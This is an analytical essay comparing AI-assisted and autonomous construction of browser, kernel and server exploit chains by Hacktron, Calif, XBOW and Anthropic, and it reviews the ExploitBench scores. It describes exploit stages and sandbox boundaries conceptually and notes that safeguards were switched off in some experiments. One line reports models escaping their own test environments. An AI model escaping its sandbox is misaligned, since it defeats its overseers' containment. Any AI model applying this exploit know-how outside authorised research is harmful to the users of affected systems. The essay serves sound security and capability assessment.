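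Pedhapati stopped the other two runs, judging that they were going in circles. Both had revealed some of the memory addresses they needed, but neither could read and write memory freely outside the engine sandbox. Each had used about a fifth as many tokens as Sol Ultra eventually did, so although Pedhapati may well be right, we don't know what longer runs would have produced. With the same person, task and target, one configuration completed the exploit, but Pedhapati's skill was not enough to get the two weaker ones through in the time they had.

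The July exploit very probably did not cross Chrome's process sandbox, though Pedhapati calls it a "full renderer exploit" in one place and a "full Chrome chain" in another. It used three flaws in V8. One gave control of memory inside the engine sandbox, another revealed addresses outside it, and the last led to control of the renderer. None of them gives the renderer access to a more privileged process. Yet the exploit started the Mac's calculator, which the process sandbox should prevent a renderer from doing. The likeliest explanation is that Pedhapati had started Chrome with the process sandbox turned off, as is common when testing this stage alone, but his post doesn't include how Chrome was started. Both Hacktron runs therefore crossed only the engine sandbox. The later run improved on the earlier one by exploiting a newer target in less time and with less help.

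Pedhapati's opinion changed more than the list of boundaries did. In the July post, Pedhapati declares exploit development as we know it "dead" for anyone who can afford enough computing power for a model of this level. Most of the six weaknesses listed in April had not appeared. Pedhapati still considers professional exploit developers relevant, but as "meta prompters and collaborators" who explore the possibilities with the model and make the judgements themselves.

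Pedhapati also notes that Sol Ultra's main agent had taken over this role towards its sub-agents, which makes it hard to say which judgements will stay human. In July, the remaining human judgements were the choice of target and model, the nudges, and the decision to give up on two of the runs. A novice could make some of these decisions, but perhaps not the last, because distinguishing slow progress from no progress takes some knowledge of the work.

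### Calif's kernel exploit on Apple's M5

A newer protection is a different test of expertise because models have less published work to draw on. Apple spent five years developing Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which it introduced with the M5 chip in its laptops and the A19 in its phones. The hardware tags each block of memory and the pointers that may use it, and stops the program if the tags don't match. An exploit that writes past the end of a block will therefore usually fail. Apple says MIE disrupts every publicly known exploit chain against recent versions of iOS.

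In May 2026 Calif announced what it believed was the first public exploit to corrupt the macOS kernel's memory on a machine with MIE. Bruce Dang found two previously unknown flaws on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. By 1 May they had a working exploit that used both flaws and ran on a real M5 machine with macOS 26.4.1 and the kernel's MIE protection on. Calif doesn't say what the model's share of the work cost.

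This is a local privilege escalation, not a full chain, because the attacker must already be running a program on the Mac as an ordinary user. In an attack from a web page, it could be at most the last stage, and it might not work even there, because a sandboxed renderer can reach much less of the kernel than an ordinary program can.

Calif had access to Mythos Preview and credits it with helping to find the flaws and assisting throughout. The wording varies here too, since Calif names Dang as the person who found them but writes a few paragraphs later that "Mythos discovered the bugs quickly". Presumably Dang was running the model. Calif says the model was fast because the flaws belonged to known types, and once it has learned to attack a type it can handle nearly any example. MIE was too new for that, and getting past it without help "can be tricky", so the human experts helped with that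 part.

Calif's project is the clearest case of a specialist handling the stage at which a model is weakest, but the evidence for that is Calif's own judgement. The company doesn't report whether it let Mythos Preview try to get past MIE alone or, if it did, how far the model got. It also chose the project partly to find out what the best models could do when paired with experts, and it announced the result as a success for that pairing.

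Calif's 55-page technical report to Apple could settle some of this. Calif promised to publish it after Apple had shipped a fix, but it does not appear to be public yet. Calif has since turned the flaws into a public challenge to exploit them again on a later version of macOS. *Calif MIE, Part I*, from August, describes an outside researcher's five days on the challenge with an agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Such an agent starts with the location of the flaws and the knowledge that someone has already exploited them despite MIE, two advantages that Calif's team didn't have in April.

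### A Chrome chain by a newcomer to browsers

Calif also built a Chrome chain that spring and published much more detail about the work. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three part-time researchers linked five new flaws with the help of Gemini, Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three of the flaws let them take over the renderer, and the other two let them move from there into Chrome's GPU process, which draws graphics. That process has more privileges than a renderer but is still restricted, so the result falls short of a full chain on an ordinary computer.

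The team found the first flaw in early March and the others about a month later. It had exploits for the renderer flaws within two weeks and a demonstration on Windows 11 at the beginning of May. The demonstration was unreliable, so the researchers worked on it on and off for several more weeks until it worked nearly every time. They earned $117,000 from Google's reward programme. Calif estimates that a leading firm would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work for the same project.

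Quang Luong, who found all five flaws, had almost no experience in browser research, so the project doesn't fit well with the idea that AI mainly helps established browser teams. But Luong did have security skills and worked alongside other researchers. Specialists moving from one field into another may turn out to be common. If AI lets many more security researchers do browser work, the number of teams able to build exploit chains could grow before novices can build any.

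Calif is unusually specific about where people made the difference. For the GPU flaws, the important step was deciding what information to show the model. The researchers asked the model for a shortlist of possible flaws, rather than sending out agents to search, and discussed each one with it until they could confirm or reject it. Later they left Claude alone to move the exploit from a test version of the JavaScript engine into Chrome, which lacked a function the exploit had relied on. Claude tried many strategies without success, then solved the problem at once after a researcher gave it a four-word hint.

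That episode comes close to a controlled comparison, since the same model failed without an expert and succeeded with one. The researcher wrote the four words in almost no time, so counting hours would make the contribution look negligible, but a person without the relevant knowledge could not have written them.

The model was better at other parts of the work. It arranged the browser's memory to make the exploit reliable, a job that can take a human developer days of small adjustments. The researchers set the reliability target and tested the result. Claude also identified an old theorem about how computers subtract numbers, from outside the researchers' field, that applied to a problem on which they were stuck. Calif concludes that "neither side could have done this alone", which is believable for these three people and the models available that spring. But a team of browser specialists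 might have succeeded without AI, and Calif's own estimate assumes that one would have.

### XBOW's six-day Chrome chain

In August, XBOW built an exploit chain that crossed both of Chrome's sandboxes. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) dates the work from 2 to 7 August, a few months before Anthropic announced the exploit chains covered in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026). XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, which *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes as a public model, so it didn't need restricted access like Calif's to Mythos Preview. XBOW's charges for the six days were roughly $40,000.

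The target was a beta version of Chrome on Windows, and all three flaws were new. The first was in one of V8's compilers and gave control of memory inside the engine sandbox. The second was in the code that decodes animated images and let the exploit write to memory outside that sandbox. The third was in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the process sandbox, so taking it over let a web page start Windows' calculator, or any other program, without a kernel exploit.

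XBOW's researchers divided the job into parallel campaigns instead of asking one agent for a complete exploit: one campaign searched broadly for flaws, one worked on each of the three stages, and one joined the results. They also developed backup routes and defined how each stage should hand over to the next, so that they could replace one part without rebuilding the others. Backup routes make the whole chain more likely to work. If each of the three stages has a single route that works half the time, the chain works 12.5% of the time, but adding a second, independent route with the same odds at every stage raises that to about 42%.

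Headlines differed on how much of the work the AI had done alone. Antipov's (2026) Russian headline, *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, translates as "XBOW's AI independently put together a chain for hacking Chrome and Windows". The Hacker News called the chain "AI-assisted", and XBOW's own account supports that description. According to Dolan-Gavitt, agents searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the exploit stages. Researchers exercised technical judgement throughout the project. They chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which components to combine. Antipov's headline is also misleading about Windows, since all three flaws were in Chrome.

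The number of people involved is harder to establish. XBOW's press release, which the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 carried as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), describes the agents working with one security researcher, but Dolan-Gavitt refers to "XBOW researchers". Perhaps one person ran the project and colleagues gave advice. The release also presents the prize as the first of its kind for an automated hacking platform, yet Dolan-Gavitt calculated the cost from logs of OpenAI's Codex. Neither account makes clear how much of the work ran on the platform that XBOW sells.

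XBOW's labour estimates are the most striking of any of these projects, but the saving depends on how many people did the work. Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months for a full Chrome chain, which is 24 to 36 person-months. XBOW's first submission to Google took two months, and the one that won the award took six days in August. The saving is 120-fold to 180-fold if one researcher did the August work, and 30-fold to 45-fold if four researchers worked all six days.

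By the formula for partial speedups, even the lowest of these figures, a 30-fold gain, is possible only if AI did about 97% of the labour instantly. This could be true of searching code and writing exploits. But the six to nine months is an estimate for chains in general, and nobody attempted this one without AI. A team can also be lucky in the flaws it finds.

The drop from two months to six days is a better measure because XBOW made both attempts, but it is still imperfect. Dolan-Gavitt doesn't say which model the first attempt used, how many people worked on it or whether it reached the same boundaries. The team presumably learned a good deal about Chrome in those two months, so part of the tenfold gain may come from practice and from tools that were ready when the second attempt began.

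Google paid $250,000, the first full-chain reward of that size under rules it had introduced in April. The payment confirms that the exploit worked, but does not show whether AI was necessary. XBOW says Google's engineers reproduced the exploit before fixing the flaws. The sum is not a record. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that a researcher known as Micky received the same amount for a sandbox escape reported in April 2025. That exploit also opened the calculator, in 70% to 80% of attempts.

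### Comparing the projects

None of these teams compared its work with that of a similarly skilled team attacking the same target without AI, or with a model working alone, so none could measure what the AI or the experts added. The teams offer estimates from experience instead. XBOW estimates that a Chrome chain used to take six to nine months, and Calif estimates six months to a year, but their gains differ widely. Calif took three months, which is two to four times faster in calendar time, and XBOW took six days, which is at least thirty times faster. Calif's researchers worked part-time and mostly with earlier models, while XBOW ran many agents at once, but nobody can say how much of the difference each of these explains.

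Most published accounts also leave out failures. Hacktron is the exception, reporting 27 failed approaches in April and two abandoned runs in July. A company that spent $40,000 and got no chain would have little reason to publish, so readers cannot tell how often this happens. If one such campaign in three succeeds, a chain costs $120,000 in model charges. XBOW's reward would still cover the model charges, though not the salaries, at a success rate as low as 16%, so the economics could hold even with many unreported failures. The six-day figure is a less reliable guide to how long a chain takes, because a team that fails twice before it succeeds has spent weeks.

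Most of the authors also have something to sell. XBOW sells customers automated attacks on their own systems. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* page promotes an AI reviewer that looks for flaws in code changes, and the company announced a partnership with OpenAI to find flaws in OpenAI's systems. Anthropic makes the model it described. Calif says it had no financial motive for its Chrome project, though it collected the rewards.

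A company that sells AI tools gains if the human contribution looks small, while one that sells experts' time gains if it looks large. In its press release, XBOW praises both its automated platform and its staff's decades of experience. The technical results deserve more confidence than claims about how much experts and models each contributed, particularly where the software's maker reproduced the exploit, as Google did with XBOW's.

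| Project | Target | Flaws | Boundaries crossed | Time and model cost | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Unnamed browser and operating system | New | Process sandbox and kernel | Not published | Worked with the model on the later stages | Built the browser primitives alone |
| Hacktron, April | Chrome 138 in Discord | Two, known | Engine sandbox; the main window had no process sandbox | One week, $2,283 | About 20 hours of steering; chose both flaws | Wrote the exploit |
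| Hacktron, July | Chrome 149 on Mac | Three, known | Engine sandbox; no sign of a process sandbox escape | Three days, $1,596.89 | Set the task; "limited nudges" | Chose the flaws, planned and wrote the exploit |
| Calif, M5 | macOS 26.4.1 | Two, new | Ordinary user to root, with MIE on | Seven days, cost not published | Expertise on MIE; tools | Helped find the flaws and assisted throughout |
| Calif, Chrome | Chrome on Windows 11 | Five, new | Engine sandbox, then into the restricted GPU process | Three months part-time, cost not published | Chose what to show the model; gave hints; checked results | Suggested candidate flaws; tuned the exploit |
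| XBOW, August | Chrome Beta on Windows | Three, new | Engine sandbox and process sandbox | Six days, about $40,000 | Chose targets, redirected searches, selected the parts to join | Searched the code and developed the stages |

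## Models working alone and novices using models

None of these teams reported letting the model attempt the same chain on its own. Anthropic ran models alone during the same months, mostly against operating systems, and its results are the best evidence for the autonomous route.

The case for models working alone rests on scale as much as on skill. A team of four can pursue one or two chains at a time, while a model that needs only a sentence of instruction can work on a thousand files at once. If it succeeds with even a small share of them, it could finish a chain before the team has settled on its first flaw. The case for novices also starts from how little instruction the model needs, because anyone can write one sentence.

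### Exploits written after one request

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Mythos Preview had exploited FreeBSD "fully autonomously", by which they meant that no person took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its ideas and reported what it found. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain interesting flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

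For FreeBSD, they also asked the model to write exploits so that they could report the most serious flaws first. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model returned a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw. The exploit gives anyone on the internet full control of a server that runs NFS, a service for sharing files over a network. The usual protections did not apply to this flaw, but exploiting it still took some ingenuity because the model had to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into a space of 200.

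The FreeBSD exploit takes an attacker from no access to root, as a full chain would, but it uses only one flaw. The vulnerable service runs inside the kernel, so the attack didn't have to escape any of the sandboxes that separate a web page from the rest of a phone. If the prediction were about taking over computers in general, then in April the autonomous route would already have had a good claim to be first. But the prediction is about the work of browser and mobile teams, and for them the exploit is mainly a sign of what a model could do against fewer barriers.

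The Linux experiment came closer to testing whether the model could link flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory-corruption flaws that others had reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each one, they asked it to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user root access, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded. That is at least 21 of the original 100 flaws, though an attacker with an account on an unpatched machine needs only one working exploit to gain root access.

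Carlini and colleagues describe two of these exploits in detail. The model built one in half a day for less than $1,000, starting from a flaw that let a program change single bits of memory it should not have been able to touch. The other cost under $2,000 and combined a flaw that revealed one byte at a time with a second flaw. These are poor starting points, and it takes a good kernel developer to get from them to root. However, both exploits depended on a permission that most hardened machines disable, and both would probably break on a kernel compiled with different settings, so a broker could not sell either without much more work.

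The model may also have relied on memory. All these flaws had been public for more than a year, and in a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs for exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because the model's exploits for previously unknown flaws were about as sophisticated, but they could not yet publish most of those exploits.

### From a patch to an exploit

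According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic's team later tried to keep models from relying on memory by testing them on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight exploits from 21 Windows kernel patches, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The first proof of concept for a Windows flaw took 31 minutes.

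The Windows result is more surprising because Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. Models seem to manage without source code better than one might expect. In the April work on closed-source programs, Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program. The researchers then gave it both the reconstruction and the original, and asked it to find flaws and check them against the original.

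The eight Windows results that Anthropic calls "full exploit chains" start from an ordinary user's account, as Calif's exploit for the M5 does. To attack Windows from a web page, an attacker would first need one of the Firefox exploits and an escape from the process sandbox.

The success rates, 44% for Firefox and 38% for Windows, matter less than they might seem to, because an attacker with a supply of flaws needs to exploit only one for each stage. Eight exploits for each program are plenty for attacking computers whose owners have not installed the updates. The experiment did not establish whether the model could have joined any of the Firefox exploits to any of the Windows ones.

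### What the model could not exploit in April

Mythos Preview's clearest failure was in attacking the Linux kernel over a network, where it found flaws but exploited none of them. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart when they share hardware. The flaw let one customer's virtual machine write to the host's memory, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be easy to crash the host using the flaw.

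In both cases the model found a real flaw but got stuck on the steps that followed. An expert might have finished the work from there, but nobody reports having tried. The Linux failure did not last long. The kernel's maintainers patched the flaw behind Anthropic's new remote exploit on 15 October, 191 days after Carlini and colleagues published their account of the failure, so Anthropic's newer model must have found the flaw by that date.

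Progress was even faster before April. In early March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) devoted a whole article, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, to working out how Opus 4.6 had exploited one Firefox flaw. A month later, Anthropic was counting hundreds of such exploits.

### The five chains of October

On 27 October, Anthropic published an account of five attack chains it had built over "the past few months" with an unreleased research model. Anthropic presents them as evidence that the model can create sophisticated multi-step exploits. The five differ a good deal in what they give an attacker, and only two are full chains.

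| Target | Where the attacker starts | What the exploit does | Full chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | The user visits a web page | Runs programs outside both sandboxes | Yes, if the user's own rights are enough |
| Safari | The user visits a web page | Reads the user's data on other websites | No; the device stays out of reach |
| Android | The attacker holds the locked phone and connects by USB | Copies photos and other data | No; it takes data from a phone already in hand |
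| Windows | The attacker can reach a server that answers HTTP/3 requests | Crashes the server | No; it gives no control |
| Linux | The attacker can reach a server that accepts multipath TCP connections | Runs commands as root | Yes, for a server |

The Chrome chain is the most relevant to browser teams. The Hacker News reports that it opened the Mac's calculator within seconds of a page loading, with no further clicks. Anthropic says that until now only a few specialist teams had combined several flaws like this.

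The model linked four flaws in this chain. The number 62, which often appears next to the chain, is the total number of Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported and Google fixed, all rated critical or high.

A malicious page that used the Safari exploit could read the visitor's email or bank account if the visitor was signed in. Ticong reports that the phone in the Android test was a locked Pixel 9. An attacker who repeats the Windows exploit can keep a server offline.

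凤凰网's *Claude揪出潜伏11年的漏洞！53分钟拿下Root* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Linux exploit with two stages. The first takes about 48 minutes and finds where the kernel is in memory, and the second takes five minutes and runs the attacker's commands as root. The 53 minutes in the headline are how long the finished attack takes to run, not how long the model took to write it. Failed attempts do not crash the server, so an attacker can try again, which an exploit developer would value highly.

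Anthropic did not publish the exploit, but the kernel's maintainers had published the fix. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat's main Linux product still lacked the fix. Four versions of Ubuntu still lacked it on 1 November, according to 凤凰网. During those weeks, anyone with a capable model could attempt what Mythos Preview had done with the Firefox and Windows patches. This exploit would probably be much harder to reproduce, since Mythos Preview had failed at remote attacks on Linux.

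Outsiders can check some of this because the software makers' patches are public, as are their credits to Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. The exception is the Android flaw, which Anthropic says Google has fixed but for which The Hacker News found no public record. The patches confirm that the flaws were real, but not that the model linked them by itself.

One of the credits, however, describes a person doing the work with a model's help. For some of the Chrome flaws, Google thanks "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". Ge also contributed to Anthropic's April post, and Anthropic describes a model doing the work with "little human involvement". The difference in wording matters little, since software makers are used to crediting people and someone has to answer for a report. But both descriptions are of the same body of work, and a reader who saw only Google's release notes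 would place it on the assisted route.

Some of the five chains may also have existed by April, when Carlini and colleagues mentioned a web page that could read data from the visitor's bank, and published fingerprints of a phone lock-screen bypass and a remote attack that crashed an operating system. Three of the October chains do the same things. The patch dates are consistent with a match, since Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in April and Apple fixed the Safari flaws in June. If they are the same exploits, the model had human help with at least the Safari chain, because the bank-data page was one of the two cases in which the researchers "worked with" the model to make a browser exploit more serious. The match is a guess, and the attributions count against it, since the April exploits came from Mythos Preview, while Anthropic attributes the October chains to a research model that it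 had not released.

### Engineers who woke to working exploits

The evidence for the novice route is one anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that engineers at Anthropic "with no formal security training" asked Mythos Preview to find remote code execution flaws overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They do not say how many engineers tried this, which software was targeted or how many overnight runs failed.

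The story is plausible because the engineers needed so little. Anthropic's specialists used a container, an ordinary coding tool and a paragraph of instructions, and the April post describes this setup well enough for a competent programmer to build one. The user doesn't have to understand an exploit to see that it works, because they can check whether it opens a program on the target machine. Carlini and colleagues were partly in this position. They write that they are not kernel developers and that they spent several days checking and explaining the two Linux exploits. They are still more confident that the exploits work than that their explanations are correct.

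But the engineers had advantages that most novices don't. The most important was access to a model that only selected organisations could use at the time. Anthropic's staff can also switch off its models' safeguards, as they did for public models in the experiment with patches, whereas an outsider who asks for an exploit may get a refusal. Anthropic found that those public models could also build exploits without safeguards, so refusals may matter more to a novice than the difference in ability between the models.

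Cost also limits what novices can do with models. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found several dozen flaws in a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, or about $20 a run. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If 4% of runs found a flaw, a novice who could afford only ten would find nothing about two times in three, while an engineer whose employer pays can run hundreds of copies overnight. Turning a flaw into an exploit then takes much more work.

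The engineers may also have had help from colleagues. Some had extensive experience of exploiting memory corruption, and Anthropic also hired professional contractors to check the model's reports. The post does not mention whether any of them helped the engineers choose a target or write the request. Someone who writes software at an AI company can also read code, fix a broken test environment and tell whether a program has really started on another machine, so even a novice in exploitation there has much more technical skill than most of the public.

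Even if accurate, the anecdote describes only single exploits. Remote code execution may be all an attacker needs against a server, but in a browser it would leave the attacker inside the process sandbox. The anecdote is therefore some evidence that novices obtained exploits in early 2026, but not that they obtained full chains.

The anecdote may be an example of the autonomous route rather than the novice one. The engineer contributed only a request before going to bed, and a specialist who typed the same request would presumably have woken to much the same exploit. The novice route differs only when the model gets stuck and the person has to help. At that point an expert might have a four-word hint, as one of Calif's researchers did, but a novice can only restart the session or pay for more attempts.

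A novice can help a model by restarting the session when it gets stuck in a loop. A persistent novice might therefore get a full exploit chain slightly before any model could produce one from a single request. Novices seem unlikely to get one before experts do, unless the experts refuse to use AI, because experts have the same models and can restart a session just as well.

McIntosh's 76-minute hunt for a Windows flaw was expert work that readers could easily mistake for something a novice could do. Setting up the working environment took about an hour, and the search itself took 13 minutes. McIntosh has worked in vulnerability research and reverse engineering for more than 15 years and writes tools for taking compiled programs apart. The 76 minutes ended when the model had confirmed the cause of the flaw, before anyone had built an exploit.

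Other researchers had also found both of the flaws McIntosh found. If people with different skills keep finding the same flaws using similar models, that would suggest that the model matters more than the person, at least for finding flaws. Two flaws are too few to show this, and the other researchers may have been experts too.

### How little is "little human involvement"?

The scale from assisted to autonomous is useful only if reports give enough detail to place a project on it. The April account of the FreeBSD exploit gives enough because it describes the setup, summarizes the request and defines autonomy, but most later descriptions are less specific.

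| Work | How the developers describe the human share | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, April | Nobody involved after the initial request | Autonomous |
| Known Linux flaws, April | No intervention after an initial prompt; people supplied the list of flaws | Autonomous, with the search already done |
| Overnight exploits, April | Engineers without security training made the request | Probably autonomous |
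| McIntosh's Windows flaws | "some human still required" | Assisted |
| Five chains, October | "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" | Near autonomous, exact place unknown |
| Server firmware, November | "Working with an internal research model, we found" | Unknown |

The wording in the last row, from Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), could equally describe a specialist using the model as a search tool or a model finding the flaw on its own overnight. The October wording is more informative, but "little" could mean anything from restarting a crashed session to telling the model which part of Chrome to attack for the last stage.

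Anthropic used the phrase "no human" in April and explained what it meant by it. The company would have had good reason to use the phrase again if the Chrome chain had met that standard. The weaker word, "little", suggests that a person contributed to the chain, although different people may have written the two posts without comparing them.

Even for exploits that meet the stricter standard, people choose the software and decide which results are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000. The shortage of human reviewers limits how fast the company can report flaws. It would limit an attacker much less, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, can test it by running it, and does not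 have to sort thousands of reports by severity or treat volunteer maintainers fairly.

Little outside evidence addresses these gaps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. This supports the claim that the model can follow a long plan, but carrying out a simulated attack is a different task from building a browser exploit.

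### How long experts stayed ahead

For browsers, the assisted route came first in the public record. Anthropic's researchers and Mythos Preview had a chain from a web page to the kernel by 7 April. The near-autonomous Chrome chain existed by 20 October, when Google released the version of Chrome that completed the fixes. Counting from 7 April, the experts were ahead by at most 196 days, or about six and a half months. Their lead could be up to a month longer, because the April post covers work from the previous month or so.

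The true figure is probably smaller, because a company has to find and report flaws before anyone can fix them. In April, Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. If Anthropic followed the same schedule in October, it could have reported the Chrome flaws as early as mid-June. The lead would then have been about ten weeks.

XBOW's lead is shorter and less certain. Dolan-Gavitt reports that the team finished its chain on 7 August, which was 74 days before Google's release, but Anthropic's chain may have been complete by then. The two groups also used different models, and XBOW's was on sale to the public. For a company that sells exploits, it would be more useful to compare XBOW's result with what the same public model could do alone. The closest example is Hacktron's July run, which used that model with only light guidance and did not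 escape the process sandbox. But Pedhapati had not asked for an escape, and the run cost about a twenty-fifth as much as XBOW's.

If the autonomous route allows no human help after the first request, none of these browser chains clearly qualifies, and experts still led in late October. The same is true of chains that reach the kernel from a web page, since the April chain did so with human help and October's Chrome chain gained only the user's own privileges. Autonomous chains on phones are even further off.

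Experts had no visible lead on servers. A model produced the FreeBSD exploit alone, and Anthropic announced it in the same post as the assisted browser chain. The two targets differ in how many barriers they have, which fits the weakest-link argument. The model could manage every stage on FreeBSD, but Chrome had a stage that models working alone could not manage for between ten weeks and seven months.

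## What tests of models acting alone measure and miss

No two of these projects had the same target, model and budget, so nobody can rank their results. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same flaws, tools and limits. They usually exclude human help too, because it could favor one model over another. Their scores are therefore direct evidence of what models can do alone. Using them to estimate what an expert could do with the same model requires guesswork, and the estimate can be too low or too high.

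### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

The most detailed of these tests is ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley built from 41 known V8 flaws. For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the patch that fixed it, a debugger and V8's source code from just before the fix, but no example exploit. V8's usual protections are on, including the engine sandbox.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities, which they call flags, in five tiers. A program checks every flag, without a human or AI judge. For the lowest tier, it records whether the model's script reached the faulty code. For the next, it runs the script on the vulnerable and fixed versions of V8 and looks for a difference, such as a crash in only the vulnerable one. To test a read primitive, it hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. For the highest flag, the exploit has to do something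 JavaScript has no way to request, using a random word that changes each time.

Models submitted 429 exploits containing a fixed memory address that they had seen or guessed. None earned credit, because an exploit has to pass three times with memory rearranged.

A run can last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit in dollars would favour cheap models and a limit in hours would favour companies with fast servers. Each model tried each flaw three times, and its score for that flaw includes every flag it earned in any run.

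Lee and Brumley tested nine models. In the main set-up, a plain program passed the model's commands to the test machine. In a second set-up, which they call "adaptive coaching", the program also sent the model scripted reminders. They also tested GPT-5.5 in a third set-up, using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of the two strongest models exploited to each level.

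| Level reached | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, reminders | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reminders | GPT-5.5, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 38 | 27 | 32 | 31 |
| Built a primitive inside the engine sandbox | 35 | 37 | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Built a primitive outside it | 21 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
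| Ran its own code | 18 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mythos Preview, the only one of the nine models that was not public, ran its own code on 18 flaws in the main set-up. Cheng and colleagues give a figure of 21, which also includes flaws on which it succeeded only with reminders. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to run its own code, on one flaw and only with Codex, its developer's own tool. In the main set-up, it had earned every flag but the last on that flaw. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, report that a second model on the benchmark's public scoreboard ran its own code on two flaws, again only with its developer's tool. This is presumably GPT-5.5 after further runs.

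Four public models besides GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the engine sandbox, but none of the four built one outside it in the main set-up.

The paper reports that GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for about half of the flaws, and primitives outside it for only one or two. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, wrote that the model had bypassed the sandbox for about half of the flaws. Bugcrowd probably mixed up the two levels.

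Outsiders can check the public models' results more easily than those of Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for the public models. They write that Anthropic supplied credits for its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, however, say the company ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

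By September the scores had risen again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an average of 11.8 flags out of 16 per run, or 12.6 with a prompt to keep going whenever the model stopped early. Mythos Preview had averaged 9.55 without the prompt and 9.9 with it. Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 runs. With ten runs per flaw, it must have done so on at least 23 of the 41 flaws.

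An even newer model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it is better at finding flaws. The "sandbox escapes" in the headline are cases of the model getting out of its own test environment, so fewer escapes don't mean the model is worse at attacking browsers.

### Scripted reminders

Adaptive coaching consists of three automatic messages, so it does not test human help. If the model goes 50 turns without submitting anything, the program prompts it to submit whatever it has. When three-quarters of the turns are used, the program shows the model how many remain and prompts it to focus on the best result still within reach. If the model stops early, the program prompts it to continue.

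These reminders raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 flaws to 22 at the level of primitives inside the engine sandbox. Some of the gain may come from work that the model would have done anyway but not submitted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8 at the same level, partly because connection errors that ended runs early became about three times as common.

With reminders, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 16 flaws, down from 18 without them, although it built primitives outside the engine sandbox on six more. The reminder to concentrate on what was within reach may have made it less likely to attempt the last step, but the drop could also be chance. If it reached the top level on 21 flaws in at least one set-up, then it did so on 13 in both, five only without reminders and three only with them. When results vary this much between sets of three runs, a difference of two is weak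 evidence of an effect.

No human helped the models, but The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* called the reminders "occasional human hints". A reader would conclude that human help gets Mythos Preview about a third of a flag more.

The program reacts only to the number of turns and to silence, and has no information about V8 or what the model is attempting. By contrast, Calif's researcher gave Claude a four-word hint that depended on understanding the problem. Hacktron's researcher told the model to drop a flaw and try another, which would count as a failure in ExploitBench because each run is tied to one flaw. The coaching results show how a model responds to prompts about time and persistence, but not what it could do if given a missing technique or a better flaw.

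An expert's advice could also make things worse. Lee and Brumley mention cases in which experienced exploit researchers expected a flaw to yield much less than Mythos Preview got from it. One case involved the exploit plan that Lee and a colleague had dismissed as too complex. If either of them had been directing the model, they might have steered it away from that plan. So a model's solo score isn't strictly a minimum for what a team would achieve with it.

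### The Firefox trial

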